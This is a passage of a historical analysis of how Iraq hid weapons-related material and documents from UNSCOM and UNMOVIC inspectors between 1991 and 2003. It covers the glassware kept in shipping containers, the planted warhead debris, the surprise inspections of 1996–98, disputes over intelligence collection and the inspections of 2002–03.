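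UNSCOM's resident monitors met pettier obstruction at the factories they visited every week. Sometimes nobody could find the key to a room, or staff went home before the inspection was over. Some sites introduced one person as director general to one team and someone else to another. UNSCOM wrote in April 1998 that such incidents were few and that working-level cooperation was generally satisfactory. It had also acknowledged in its October 1997 report that Iraq did not hinder most inspections. Iraq seems to have reserved its heavier methods for a limited number of places.

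### Cleansed rooms, false papers and coached witnesses

When inspectors got in, they regularly found what UNSCOM's 1999 annex called "missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers". These signs showed that something had been removed, but rarely what. Inspectors could learn more when they caught someone removing material. Spertzel described a document search at a university where inspectors had deliberately blocked the stairs. A man ran down with papers under his arm and claimed they were his wife's medical records, but they were important documents on Iraq's work with ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans.

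Iraq sometimes cleared documents from a site long before inspectors visited. In March 1998 inspectors found a paper from 1993 about al-Farouk, a factory that had built launchers for long-range missiles. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998), an unofficial text of a briefing by the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, describes its contents. At a meeting on 20 February 1993 the factory undertook to ensure that no official documents connected with UNSCOM's work remained on its premises or at any establishment it dealt with. Staff were to move papers to "alternative sites" and destroy "soiled" ones, except for commercial records. Iraq had told UNSCOM that every factory in the missile programme had given up its documents for destruction by October 1991.

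UNSCOM took "alternative sites" to mean hiding places, which is the natural reading of an order to clear a factory of whatever inspectors might want. The exception also interested UNSCOM, because contracts had been among its most useful evidence. The contracts listed what Iraq had bought abroad, and so what it still had to account for.

Iraq also gave inspectors false leads. Spertzel described many falsified documents and dummy purchasing companies that took a long time to investigate. Yurechko gave an example in which Iraq handed over records of how many ballpoint pens it had bought in the 1980s, but not records of its purchases for biological weapons. Real but trivial papers can be more effective than forgeries, because inspectors have to read them and can't complain that they are false.

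Iraqi officials also coached witnesses. According to Butler, they did so until August 1997 to support the false date Iraq had given for destroying its missile launchers. Spertzel once asked Rihab Taha, a leading figure in the biological programme, why she kept lying when she knew the inspectors could tell, and she answered, "It is not a lie when you are ordered to lie."

UNSCOM still found interviews useful, because several witnesses have to learn the same story and keep it consistent under unexpected questions. In September 1997 Iraq let inspectors talk to senior men from the Special Republican Guard, the intelligence service and the missile force. The conversations were constructive in tone, but the answers were fragmentary and often contradictory. Contradictions showed UNSCOM where to look next, but seldom which version was true.

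### The glassware in the shipping containers

The best documented case of long-term hiding concerns 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons. Iraq removed them from Muthanna, its main chemical weapons plant, before the first inspectors arrived in 1991. In 1996 UNSCOM found several undeclared pieces of equipment from Muthanna and questioned Iraq about them. Iraq presented the glassware in August 1997, and inspectors supervised its destruction that year.

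Iraq said it had packed the equipment into 20 shipping containers and kept them at Taji, north of Baghdad, from 1991 to 1996. UNSCOM checked aerial photographs of the light-bulb factory there and found no containers in 1994 but all 20 by the middle of 1995. It concluded that Iraq had repeatedly moved them between several places in Baghdad. Iraq revised its account in 1998, but inspectors left the country before they could check it on the ground. The glassware had filled only two of the containers, and UNSCOM wanted to be sure that nothing else from Muthanna was missing.

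Shipping containers are good hiding places because they look alike and one lorry can move them. Years later, inspectors could learn from aerial photographs that a row of containers had been absent on a certain date, but they could not have learned from them which of the thousands of containers in a city of several million people held glassware.

Moving material also makes tips go stale. Ritter claimed that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days. Suppose that an informant sees an item at a random point in such a cycle. The chance that it is still there $d$ days later, when inspectors arrive, is

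$$P = \frac{30 - d}{30}$$

for any delay up to 30 days, and zero after that. If the inspectors arrive after ten days, the chance is 67%. After 20 days it is 33%, and after a month the tip is worthless. A defector first had to leave the country and convince a foreign intelligence service that he was genuine, and that service had to pass the tip to UNSCOM, so a month was not long.

The claim deserves some suspicion. Ritter's summary gives no evidence for the figure of 30 days, and such a rule could explain any failed search, since an empty building could always mean that the trucks had come the week before. Ritter used the claim to explain why inspectors might no longer be able to find the parts of three nuclear weapons that Iraq was supposedly hiding. UNSCOM's informants had named SSO officers and identified the type of truck, but the American search after 2003 found no such weapons.

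### Planted and missing debris

Iraq declared 45 "special" warheads, made for chemical or biological agents, and said it had destroyed them all in 1991. In 1992 it planted parts of ordinary warheads at its destruction sites, which made the remains seem to match its declaration. This false evidence misled UNSCOM's inspectors until February 1998.

Inspectors began to uncover the deception in August 1997, when they dug up a few pieces of special warheads at P3, a site where Iraq had never declared destroying any. Iraq said that a farmer had found the pieces elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted destroying warheads at P3, and in March 1998 it said there had been ten, all chemical. By then UNSCOM had found the remains of 15, most probably biological.

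After the excavations, UNSCOM could account for 43 to 45 of the 45 special warheads. The planted debris therefore did not hide a large stock of undeclared warheads, at least among those UNSCOM knew about. Iraq may have planted it to hide which agents it had loaded and when it had destroyed them. The count still depended on Iraq's unverified figure for how many warheads it had made.

Elsewhere, Iraq said it had taken debris away. When inspectors excavated al-Alam in September 1997, everything they found fitted on one 12-ton truck, although Iraq claimed to have buried nine truckloads there. A few days after they left, Iraq announced it had secretly dug up the site in 1992 and melted most of the parts. UNSCOM then looked for ingots from the metal Iraq said it had melted there and elsewhere, and found about 50 of an expected 200 tonnes. Iraq replied it had dumped some of the rest in rivers and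 canals.

Iraq may well have been telling the truth by this stage, because it had a motive in 1992 to hide its progress in building missile engines. But it offered each new explanation only after a search had found less than expected, and each was harder to check than the last.

### Were any of the convoys decoys?

A decoy convoy carries nothing of interest and is sent to draw the inspectors or their cameras away from the real cargo. Iraq had the means to send one, but neither the 1999 annex nor UNSCOM's 1998 briefing on concealment identifies any convoy as a decoy. UNSCOM did document other kinds of decoy, such as the warhead debris and the dummy companies. Iraq also declared that some of its fixed missile launchers from the 1991 war were decoys, presumably to fool enemy aircraft.

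UNSCOM did not always know what the real convoys carried. At Falluja in June 1991, inspectors photographed the cargo. At al-Alam the next month, photographs showed more than a hundred vehicles but not what they carried. In June 1996, during a standoff, a U-2 photographed vehicles moving at SSO and Special Republican Guard sites next to presidential areas, and UNSCOM "assessed" that the movement was related to concealment. In August and September 1997, it again saw convoys set off in direct reaction to inspections, and treated this as further evidence that concealment was continuing. UNSCOM did not know what was in the trucks in any of these later cases.

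The trucks may have left for reasons unrelated to weapons. The SSO and the Guard protected Saddam Hussein, and they would have wanted to move their files, their equipment and perhaps him whenever foreigners came near. If trucks would have left nine times in ten when a site held banned weapons, and eight times in ten when it held only the president's secrets, then seeing them leave would raise the odds of weapons by only an eighth. UNSCOM accepted that its investigation ran into Iraq's legitimate security concerns, but it drew stronger conclusions from the trucks than the evidence justified.

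The SSO deceived inspectors about things that were not weapons. It ran a laboratory that tested Saddam Hussein's food and clothing. Iraq declared it as a Ministry of Trade laboratory, and Qusay planned to deny owning it even if inspectors confronted him. Inspectors examined the laboratory believing that it belonged to the ministry. If they had discovered the lie, they would have had good reason to suspect, wrongly, that it was a weapons laboratory.

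UNSCOM also suspected that Iraq had staged the discovery of the documents at the chicken farm. The ten or so shipping containers that disappeared before the handover were there on 26 July 1995 and gone by 9 August, the day after Kamal reached Jordan. On 9 August trucks were coming and going, and there were boxes stacked near where inspectors later found the crates. Iraq said the containers had been for the potato harvest, but none appeared in photographs from other years. Defectors said the papers had been in several places around Baghdad, including the homes of senior officials, until the SSO collected them. Butler told the Security Council that the SSO might have sorted them at the farm and left only what it was willing to lose, but he conceded that he lacked strong evidence for this.

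### Iraq's reply

In 1998 Iraq's official position was that the state had stopped hiding things in late 1991 and dismantled the machinery for it, and that Hussein Kamal had carried on privately until he left in 1995. Iraq also told UNSCOM that Kamal had ordered a programme to hide documents, destroy duplicates and copy papers on to microfiche, and that the programme ran until February 1993 without the other leaders' knowledge. In a letter in autumn 1997, now in the United Nations archives, Iraq complained that after thousands of intrusive inspections UNSCOM was still pursuing "deliberate prolongation".

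Kamal was easy to blame because he was dead by then. The Iraq Survey Group noticed the same habit after 2003, when former officials held by the Americans often blamed people who had died or fled. But the story was partly true. The group concluded that Kamal and Qusay had together organised the deception of the inspectors in the early 1990s. UNSCOM thought the al-Farouk paper disproved the claim that one man was responsible, but the military industries still answered to Kamal in 1993, so an order to a missile factory could have come from him.

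Other evidence makes it harder to hold one minister responsible. The al-Atheer report attributed the orders of April 1991 to a committee, and Tariq Aziz admitted that he himself had decided to deny the biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted in 1997 that the Guard and the intelligence service had also taken part. It is very unlikely that one minister could have used the president's own guards for four years without the president knowing.

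Whether the concealment had stopped in 1995 is a separate question, and UNSCOM's evidence on it was much thinner, as the table shows.

| Part of the model | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Special Republican Guard moved and hid material in 1991–92 | Aerial photographs, participants, Iraq's admission | Strong |
| Intelligence service bought banned parts in secret | The 1995 gyroscope shipments, Iraq's admission | Strong, though one official denied it |
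| Military industries took part | Iraq's admission, the 1993 al-Farouk paper | Strong up to 1993 |
| SSO directed the operation | Interviews, informants and UNSCOM's inference, with support from detainees after 2003 | Fair |
| Presidential secretary chaired the committee | Unnamed sources who agreed in outline | Fair at best, with no document |
| Iraq cleared papers during inspections in 1997 | Video and eyewitnesses | Strong, but nobody knows what the papers were |
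| Iraq was still hiding banned weapons after 1995 | Truck movements, defectors, gaps in the material balance | Weak |

The Iraq Survey Group found that the Guard had orders to hide weapons material "prior to 1996", which is consistent with Iraq's claim that the organised effort ended around the time of Kamal's defection. The finding does not prove the claim, because the group relied largely on testimony from former officials, who had their own reasons to say the activity had already ended.

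UNSCOM asked Iraq for documents that would settle the matter. The list from the 1998 briefing, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes the presidential orders to mislead the inspectors, the minutes of Aziz's committee, orders assigning Guard officers to concealment, and the report of any investigation into the farm. Iraq replied that none of them existed. It also refused to discuss whether concealment had continued after 1995 unless UNSCOM first proved that it had. UNSCOM could get that proof only from the SSO and the Guard, so from March 1996 it sent inspectors to their buildings.

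## 1996 to 1998: surprise inspections aimed at the concealment organisations

Before 1996, UNSCOM's search teams mostly went to places where they expected to find weapons, machines or archives. From March 1996, teams went to the barracks, offices and garages of the people UNSCOM suspected of hiding them. The teams still hoped to find papers or missile parts, but a visit could be useful even if they found none. Officers who thought the inspectors were getting close would have to radio for instructions and send trucks, and UNSCOM could record both. Inspectors filmed from the gates, a U-2 aircraft photographed the area, and some inspectors secretly carried radio scanners.

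The approach became known as "Shake the Tree", according to *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), an issue of Mylroie's Iraq newsletter, which was harshly critical of the Clinton administration. The issue drew on two articles about the inspections that Barton Gellman published in The Washington Post on 11 and 12 October 1998.

UNSCOM gave the Security Council a plainer reason in the United Nations report of April 1996. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991, so UNSCOM had to search for them, and a search that found nothing would help clear Iraq of suspicion. The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* presents the change as a response to Iraq's renewed obstruction in January and February 1996, and UNSCOM had received fewer documents since mid-February. But UNSCOM had chosen the first sites from information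 it developed in late 1995, so it would probably have inspected them anyway.

UNSCOM could study the U-2's film only after the aircraft had landed, so it might learn that a truck had left a barracks, but too late to follow it.

### Delays in March 1996

The first team was in Iraq from 8 to 17 March 1996 and visited 14 sites, five of which Iraq delayed it from entering. The team waited more than 17 hours on 8 March, while Ekeus spent the night on the telephone with Tariq Aziz, working out how it could enter. It waited 12 hours at another site on 11 March, about three hours at each of two sites outside Baghdad on 14 March, and four hours at a fifth the next day. Iraq opened the fifth site only when the inspectors made clear they were ready to give up and leave.

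After such delays, UNSCOM conceded that it could not tell whether banned items or documents had been in the buildings when the team arrived, and added that Iraq's behaviour could only increase the suspicion that they existed. The delays showed which places Iraq most wanted to keep foreigners out of, but an army guarding its president would also have delayed entry to those places, even if they held nothing banned.

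Iraq also cut short an attempt to get the answers by interview. In May it admitted that Special Republican Guard officers had looked after the documents later found at the chicken farm, and said it had burned others at a second farm west of Baghdad a few days before the handover. It claimed that a girlfriend of Hussein Kamal had told it about the collection, but later withdrew that story. Iraq stopped cooperating when the interviewers turned to the security services.

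### June 1996 and the procedures for sensitive sites

In June UNSCOM sent another team, mainly to sites of the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard, the army's larger elite force. Iraq refused entry to four of the six sites. The Security Council demanded access in a new resolution on 12 June, but Iraq turned the inspectors away again the next day.

The inspectors surrounded the sites they could not enter and tried to watch two of them, south-west of Baghdad, from a helicopter. According to the chief inspector's report, included in Ekeus's *Letter dated 11 July 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (1996), the Iraqi pilot on board refused to let the helicopter fly over the first site at 8.33 a.m. on 14 June and over the second at 8.40. About twenty minutes later, inspectors on the ground saw soldiers manning an anti-aircraft gun in the helicopter's path, and Iraqi escorts stopped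 them from filming it. The helicopter went back to base.

Iraq promised to leave the guns unmanned and allowed a second flight. By 12.30 soldiers were at all three guns. Iraqi officials first called this a training exercise, then a security alert. The helicopter left at three o'clock, and most of the soldiers left soon after. The inspectors had seen one site from the air but not the other, and had no pictures of either. They could guard the outside of the second site but could not see what anyone was doing inside.

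During the standoffs, the U-2 photographed vehicles that UNSCOM linked to concealment, at SSO and Guard facilities next to presidential areas. According to Mylroie, one of the sites that Iraq closed in June had appeared to contain Scud missiles. Mylroie also reports that Ekeus got little support from the White House, where the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, told him, "Don't give us sweaty palms." Ekeus withdrew the team and flew to Baghdad.

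Ekeus and Aziz signed a joint statement on 22 June. Iraq again promised immediate and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. In a joint programme of work, Iraq accepted for the first time that UNSCOM could investigate concealment. Ekeus issued special procedures, which UNSCOM called "modalities", for inspecting sites that Iraq considered sensitive. The inspectors could still arrive without notice and watch the exits. Iraq had to freeze all movement on the site, and the inspectors had to wait for a senior official before going in. Ekeus later told the Iraq Inquiry that the procedures "implied some delay of access".

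Warning time, the interval before inspectors control the exits, hardly changed. Evidence was at risk afterwards, while Iraqi staff were inside and the inspectors waited to enter. With the perimeter guarded, an hour's wait would do little harm to a search for a missile launcher, but staff could destroy paper and computer disks in that time. The inspectors had only Iraq's promise that staff would leave the records alone.

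UNSCOM had expected the procedures to apply to very few places. But according to the United Nations report of October 1996, the sites that Iraq classed as sensitive belonged to the intelligence service, the General Security Service, the SSO, the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard. These included most of the organisations that UNSCOM was investigating, so the procedures applied where a delay could do the most damage.

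### July 1996: concrete pillars

Iraq found a way round the June agreement in less than a month. On 16 July its officials stopped a new team on the road to a site, before it reached the gate, because the route passed through "presidential areas". They did the same on 18 July. The Independent called this the agreement's first test. Ekeus ended the mission on 19 July. Aziz then attributed the incidents to confusion on both sides and offered to accompany a visit, which took place on 21 July, five days after the first attempt.

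The site turned out to be a Special Republican Guard base for transport and communications. The Iraqis admitted that some of the vehicles seen nearby might have looked suspicious, but said they had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of a Scud missile. UNSCOM asked when the pillars had moved, where they had come from and where they were now. Army engineers do move pillars, so the explanation could have been true even though it sounds like an excuse, and after five days a visit could not establish whether it was.

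The inspectors disagreed about tactics. One of Mylroie's sources recalled that some wanted to leave as soon as Iraq blocked them and report to the Security Council, which might then support a military strike. Ekeus thought that was unrealistic, since Washington had not backed him in June. He also believed that UNSCOM must go to a site only for a genuine purpose and then insist on entry, because using inspections merely to provoke a crisis would prove Iraq's complaint against it.

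### 1997: what left the sites

UNSCOM resumed large inspections in March 1997, aiming at sites connected with the hiding places, transport and secret purchasing. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of his letter of 15 June, Aziz protested that he and Ekeus had agreed in October 1996 to review the missile, chemical and biological files in turn and close them, and that UNSCOM had abandoned this plan in favour of inspections on a scale not seen for years. Iraq had refused access to three sites on 10 and 12 June, and inspectors saw people removing material from sites during that round. The Security Council responded by suspending its regular reviews of sanctions, one of Iraq's few routes to relief.

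Two incidents that September tested the freeze. On 13 September an inspector in an UNSCOM helicopter was photographing vehicles moving inside a site that Iraq had declared sensitive when an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, quotes Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus that summer, as complaining three days later that Iraq had not followed the agreed procedures, including the freeze. On 17 September inspectors waiting outside another site watched people burn papers for 50 minutes. Inspectors at the gates could see and film the violations, but the procedures gave them no way to intervene.

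A less formal arrival worked better for Diane Seaman, who was leading a biological team on unannounced monitoring visits that month. Ritter told Frontline about her, and explained in its *What It Took* that a team would normally come to the front of a building, shake hands and drink tea with the director first. UNSCOM's 1999 annex on obstruction records that inspectors obtained an SSO document in September about biological activities and materials that could have civilian or military uses. Seaman's team probably found it. When inspectors tried to follow it up at an SSO site in a presidential area, Iraq refused them entry.

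The paper gave UNSCOM good reason to look further, but it did not prove that the SSO had weapons. The SSO also ran the laboratory that tested the president's food, and an outsider would have found it hard to tell a paper about testing for bacteria from one about growing them.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and gave them seven days to leave. It then blocked any team that included an American, and monitoring stopped until 22 November. According to the United Nations report of April 1998, UNSCOM then found that Iraq had moved equipment it was supposed to leave under observation. When Butler asked where the equipment had been, officials replied that the information was not necessary. Inspectors found no direct evidence that anyone had used it for banned work, although Iraq had known that it would not be monitored during those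 three weeks.

### The presidential sites

In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team under Ritter after one day. Butler withdrew it, and both sides moved towards war. According to Gellman's account, which Mylroie summarised, the United States contributed to the withdrawal by asking Butler on 15 January to remove Ritter from Baghdad and call off a planned search of the SSO's headquarters.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum of understanding with Iraq in Baghdad on 23 February, in which Iraq again promised full access. The memorandum created special procedures for eight named presidential sites, where senior diplomats chosen by Annan would accompany the inspectors. Elsewhere the existing rules applied, including an expanded version of the 1996 procedures that Butler had recently put to Aziz.

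Warning time increased greatly for these eight sites, unlike for the sensitive ones. Iraq knew the list from the day of signing, several weeks before the first visits, and so had time to remove anything that fitted on a lorry. The inspectors did not expect to find much. They used the visits to clarify the boundaries and survey the buildings, so that later teams would notice any changes. UNSCOM hoped that some later visits would be unannounced, but the two sides disagreed about whether inspectors could keep coming back.

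For a while, the memorandum worked better elsewhere. In March the team that Iraq had stopped in January returned and entered every site it chose, including the Ministry of Defence, under the expanded procedures. That month UNSCOM also found the 1993 papers from the al-Farouk factory about moving missile documents out of inspectors' reach.

Sandy Berger, the US national security adviser, and Madeleine Albright pressed Butler to replace Ritter as the team's leader, and he did so on 3 March. Other team leaders revolted. The American ambassador to the UN, Bill Richardson, urged Butler to keep Ritter and got President Clinton, who had known nothing of the dispute, to send a message praising UNSCOM's work. Ritter led the inspection after all.

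### The air force document

In July 1998 inspectors searched the headquarters of the Iraqi air force in Baghdad, looking for records of how Iraq had made, stored and disposed of its chemical and biological weapons. They found a document listing the "special weapons" that Iraq had used between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. Iraqi officials immediately took it from the chief inspector, though members of the team had already recorded some of the figures. The Security Council demanded the document's return, but Iraq kept it until late 2002, then gave it to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor.

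These were the figures that put Iraq's use of chemical bombs about 6,000 below its declared total. UNSCOM's balance for such bombs has the form

$$R = P - U - D$$

where $P$ is the number Iraq made or imported, $U$ the number it used in the war, $D$ the number destroyed or lost, and $R$ the number that should remain. If the other figures are right and $U$ is 6,000 too high, then $R$ is 6,000 too low. By comparison, inspectors had supervised the destruction of some 38,000 chemical munitions of all kinds, empty and filled, since 1991.

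One document could have so much effect because UNSCOM had started from Iraq's own figure for $U$ and had no independent check on it. Inspectors could dig up the wreckage of a missile that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991, but they could not count the fragments of bombs dropped on Iran ten years earlier. Overstating the number used in a war would therefore be an effective way for a government to hide surplus bombs.

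The document does not prove that Iraq was hiding 6,000 bombs. It may have left out some units or raids, and Iraq's declared figure may have been a careless estimate made years later. Some of the missing bombs might also have been among those Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991 without counting them. Iraq could have handed over the document at once and made any of these arguments. Instead it withheld the document, which might have explained the gap, for more than four years.

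In a similar case, Iraq had said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, and that they no longer mattered because their contents must have decayed. In 1997 and 1998 UNSCOM recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former store and found the agent still 94 to 97% pure. Nerve agents generally keep less well, so the danger from the missing bombs would have depended on what they held.

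| Inspections | How Iraq responded | Movement that UNSCOM recorded | Main find that UNSCOM reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Delays of 3 to 17 hours at 5 of 14 sites | None mentioned | None |
| June 1996 | Refused 4 of 6 sites | Vehicles at SSO and Guard sites | None |
| July 1996 | Blocked the road twice, then allowed a visit | Long objects, which Iraq called concrete pillars | None |
| June 1997 | Refused 3 sites | People removing material | None |
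| September 1997 | Delays and refusals | Vehicles, files and burning paper | SSO paper on biological materials |
| January 1998 | Stopped the team after one day | None mentioned | None |
| March 1998 | Allowed entry everywhere | None mentioned | 1993 papers on hiding missile documents |
| July 1998 | Seized the document | None mentioned | Figures for chemical weapons used in the 1980s |

These rounds produced three important finds, all documents, and no weapons. UNSCOM admitted in 1999 that Iraq would ultimately block such inspections rather than let them uncover banned material. UNSCOM still found an incriminating document in the one round Iraq did not obstruct, so Iraq gained little from allowing it.

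### Scanners under the inspectors' clothes and boxes on the roof

UNSCOM still depended on governments for intelligence. Ritter acknowledged in the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* that one of them was Israel, whose help was especially awkward for a UN body working in an Arab country. Ritter told Sutterlin (1998), in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History Project, that he had been a Marine Corps intelligence officer until shortly before he joined UNSCOM in September 1991.

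In 1995, on a trip to Israel, Ritter proposed that inspectors listen to the Iraqis' radios. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), based on interviews with American and UN officials, gives the fullest account of what followed. Israel was to supply commercial scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. Ekeus approved the "special collection missions" in 1996, and inspectors took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

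The inspectors soon mapped the frequencies used by the SSO, the Special Republican Guard, the presidential secretary's office and the directorate that escorted inspectors. According to the officials, the inspectors recorded warnings that they were coming and instructions to hide contraband. That would be much stronger evidence of continued concealment than aerial photographs of trucks. But Lippman and Gellman quote no transcript, Iraqi officers may have used code words, and "contraband" was the officials' description. The officers might have been hiding papers about the president's security.

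The recordings could not help a team at a gate, because they first had to be carried abroad and decoded. The officials said inspectors never had access to the conversations in real time. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Washington Post report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that American and British support had let UNSCOM watch concealment efforts "as they happened during surprise inspections". That report may have referred to other kinds of intelligence. UNSCOM did learn from these radio recordings how the Iraqis worked, but they did not shorten the Iraqis' warning time.

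In March 1998 the United States took over the listening and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that relayed signals by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. American officials said that Ekeus and Butler had feared what might happen to inspectors if they were caught carrying scanners. Ritter believed that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain control. He told Vest and Madsen (1999) that the Americans ran the operation but insisted that a foreigner with an American security clearance operate the equipment.

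Washington now gave the results only to Butler and Duelfer. It excluded Ritter, partly because American authorities were investigating whether he had passed secrets to Israel. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the National Security Agency returned edited ones, so UNSCOM could not tell from them everything its own equipment had picked up. Some UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at the agency's headquarters.

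In March 1999, newspapers reported a second operation. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave messages. UNSCOM neither knew of this operation nor benefited from it, according to the Washington Post report cited in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. If the report was right, this operation was harder to defend than the scanners, because it used a system that Iraq had accepted for watching factories.

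### Was Iraq right about the spying?

Iraq's foreign minister complained in September 1996 that the United States was using UNSCOM to collect military intelligence. Ekeus met him on 4 October and called the allegation baseless, although he had approved the radio missions that year. He may have meant only that UNSCOM was not collecting for Washington, which he could still have believed. A year later Iraq complained to the Security Council that the U-2 was an American spy plane that watched Iraq's leaders and had supplied misleading information to create the crises of June and September 1997.

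The core of the complaint was true, whatever UNSCOM intended. The SSO and the Guard both protected Saddam Hussein and, UNSCOM believed, hid the weapons. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who learned how they hid a missile part would also learn something about how they moved the president. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Lippman and Gellman report that Washington kept information that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government, though American officials said it proved of little value.

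Reporters and officials disagreed about the operation's purpose. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, described one designed to penetrate Iraq's intelligence apparatus and track Saddam Hussein's movements, but could not establish whether it aimed to overthrow him. American officials told Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, that the information was a by-product of the search for weapons. Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone to spy. CBS News also reported Ritter's claim that CIA officers had served on an inspection team in June 1996, when inspectors tried to enter the Guard's barracks.

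It seems likely that the inspectors who planned the searches were looking for weapons, and that parts of the American government used the searches for something else. Iraq could not have told the two purposes apart. A guard commander who believed that foreign intelligence services were looking for the president had reason to delay the inspectors whether or not he had anything banned to hide. The inspections therefore gave Iraq another reason to conceal things.

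Washington also weakened the inspections more directly. Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused Washington of holding UNSCOM back. He said Albright had twice called Butler to prevent inspections, including a search for hidden missiles. Albright admitted discussing timing and tactics but denied telling Butler how to do his job. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Irish Times as *US `tried to halt weapons inspections'*, some of these interventions came on days when American officials were threatening Iraq with force if it turned inspectors away.

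According to Gellman's October articles, the administration decided after a policy review in the spring of 1998 to slow UNSCOM's most confrontational work, "to take the trigger out of Butler's hands", as one senior official put it. Every blocked inspection forced Washington either to threaten war or to back down in public, and it was losing the diplomatic support it needed for war. Its priority was to keep the sanctions in place. Officials had a reasonable case for not letting inspectors decide when the United States would fight, but without the threat of war, Iraq could refuse entry at much less risk.

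### December 1998

Iraq stopped the search inspections in August 1998 but allowed some monitoring until the end of October. It backed down in mid-November, when American air strikes were imminent, and the inspectors returned to work for about a month. In December it refused them entry to an office of the ruling Ba'ath Party in Baghdad.

On 15 December Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq had not cooperated fully. A UN diplomat, quoted by The Washington Post and then by Edwards in *Iraq and Arms Inspectors*, said Butler could have used the same facts to report some 300 inspections with difficulties in five, or under 2%. But most of the 300 were probably routine inspections, many of which Iraq had never obstructed. If the aim was to find hidden weapons, the few refusals mattered more than their share of the total suggests.

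Critics also questioned how Butler wrote the report. Ritter claimed that American officials had told Butler to sharpen its language to justify bombing. The claim is consistent with Butler's frequent calls with Washington earlier in the year, but Ritter had left UNSCOM four months before the report and had fallen out with both Butler and Washington.

Butler ordered his inspectors out of Baghdad because he expected an attack, and on 16 December American and British forces began four days of air strikes. Iraq had stopped inspections in August, but it did not expel the inspectors in December. FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, later objected when a newspaper repeatedly got this sequence of events wrong.

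The choice of targets for Desert Fox revived the question of whether UNSCOM's inspections had been used for spying. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, reported that the targets included places where Saddam Hussein slept. The United States could have learned about these from satellites, defectors or its own agents, so the target list does not prove that UNSCOM's work helped to choose them. But the strikes were consistent with Iraq's warnings over the previous two years that inspections were mapping the president's security.

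Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. On 30 January 1999, with the Commission's credibility under attack, the Security Council set up a panel to propose a new inspection system, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UN inspectors did not search for hidden weapons in Iraq again until November 2002.

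## After 1998: what Iraq had and had not been hiding

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and put Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, in charge. Iraq refused to admit the new body until the United States threatened to invade. In November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which demanded a new declaration of Iraq's weapons programmes and let inspectors interview Iraqis without government observers, inside or outside the country. Blix's teams began inspections on 27 November.

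### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

The inspectors now got the access that UNSCOM had fought over for years. By 28 February 2003 they had made more than 550 visits to about 350 sites, all without notice, according to UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003), a quarterly report to the Security Council. They went to presidential sites, military camps, universities and private houses. Iraq nearly always let them in promptly, and they saw no convincing evidence that it had known they were coming. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* gives the final count as 731 inspections by 18 March, more than six a day, at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before.

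UNMOVIC had some better tools than UNSCOM. Its second base, in Mosul, cut travel times in the north, and surveillance aircraft could send digital pictures to New York within hours, whereas UNSCOM had waited for film. But Iraq accepted the surveillance flights only on 10 February, and the first took place a week later, so they cannot explain the good access inspectors had in December and January. The threat of invasion probably explains it, since American forces were gathering in the Gulf and turning a team back at a gate could have given Washington its reason to attack.

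The inspectors found few banned items, and Iraq had itself declared the most important of them. Its declaration of 7 December described a new missile, the al-Samoud 2, and reported tests in which it had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq also admitted importing a large number of anti-aircraft missile engines to build such missiles, in breach of the arms embargo. In February a panel of experts from six countries agreed that every version of the al-Samoud 2 could exceed the limit, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy them all. It also ordered the destruction of chambers for casting rocket motors, which UNSCOM had disabled and Iraq had repaired. Inspectors found some undeclared empty chemical munitions in a military store and a few more at Taji.

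The declaration was more than 12,000 pages long but contained little new information about the old programmes. Its biological part was essentially a reorganised version of one from 1997. UNMOVIC wanted documents, witnesses or physical remains that would support Iraq's account of what it had destroyed in 1991. In February Iraqi crews dug at al-Azzizziyah, where Iraq claimed to have destroyed its biological bombs, and reported finding two complete bombs and the remains of 118 others. Papers that Iraq handed over the same month contained no new evidence.

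UNMOVIC had the most trouble with interviews. It asked 28 people to talk without an official present, and at first all of them refused. After Iraq promised to "encourage" them, three agreed. A scientist who met the inspectors alone could not have proved afterwards what he had not told them, so having an observer offered some protection. This would have been a reason to refuse whether or not he knew of hidden weapons.

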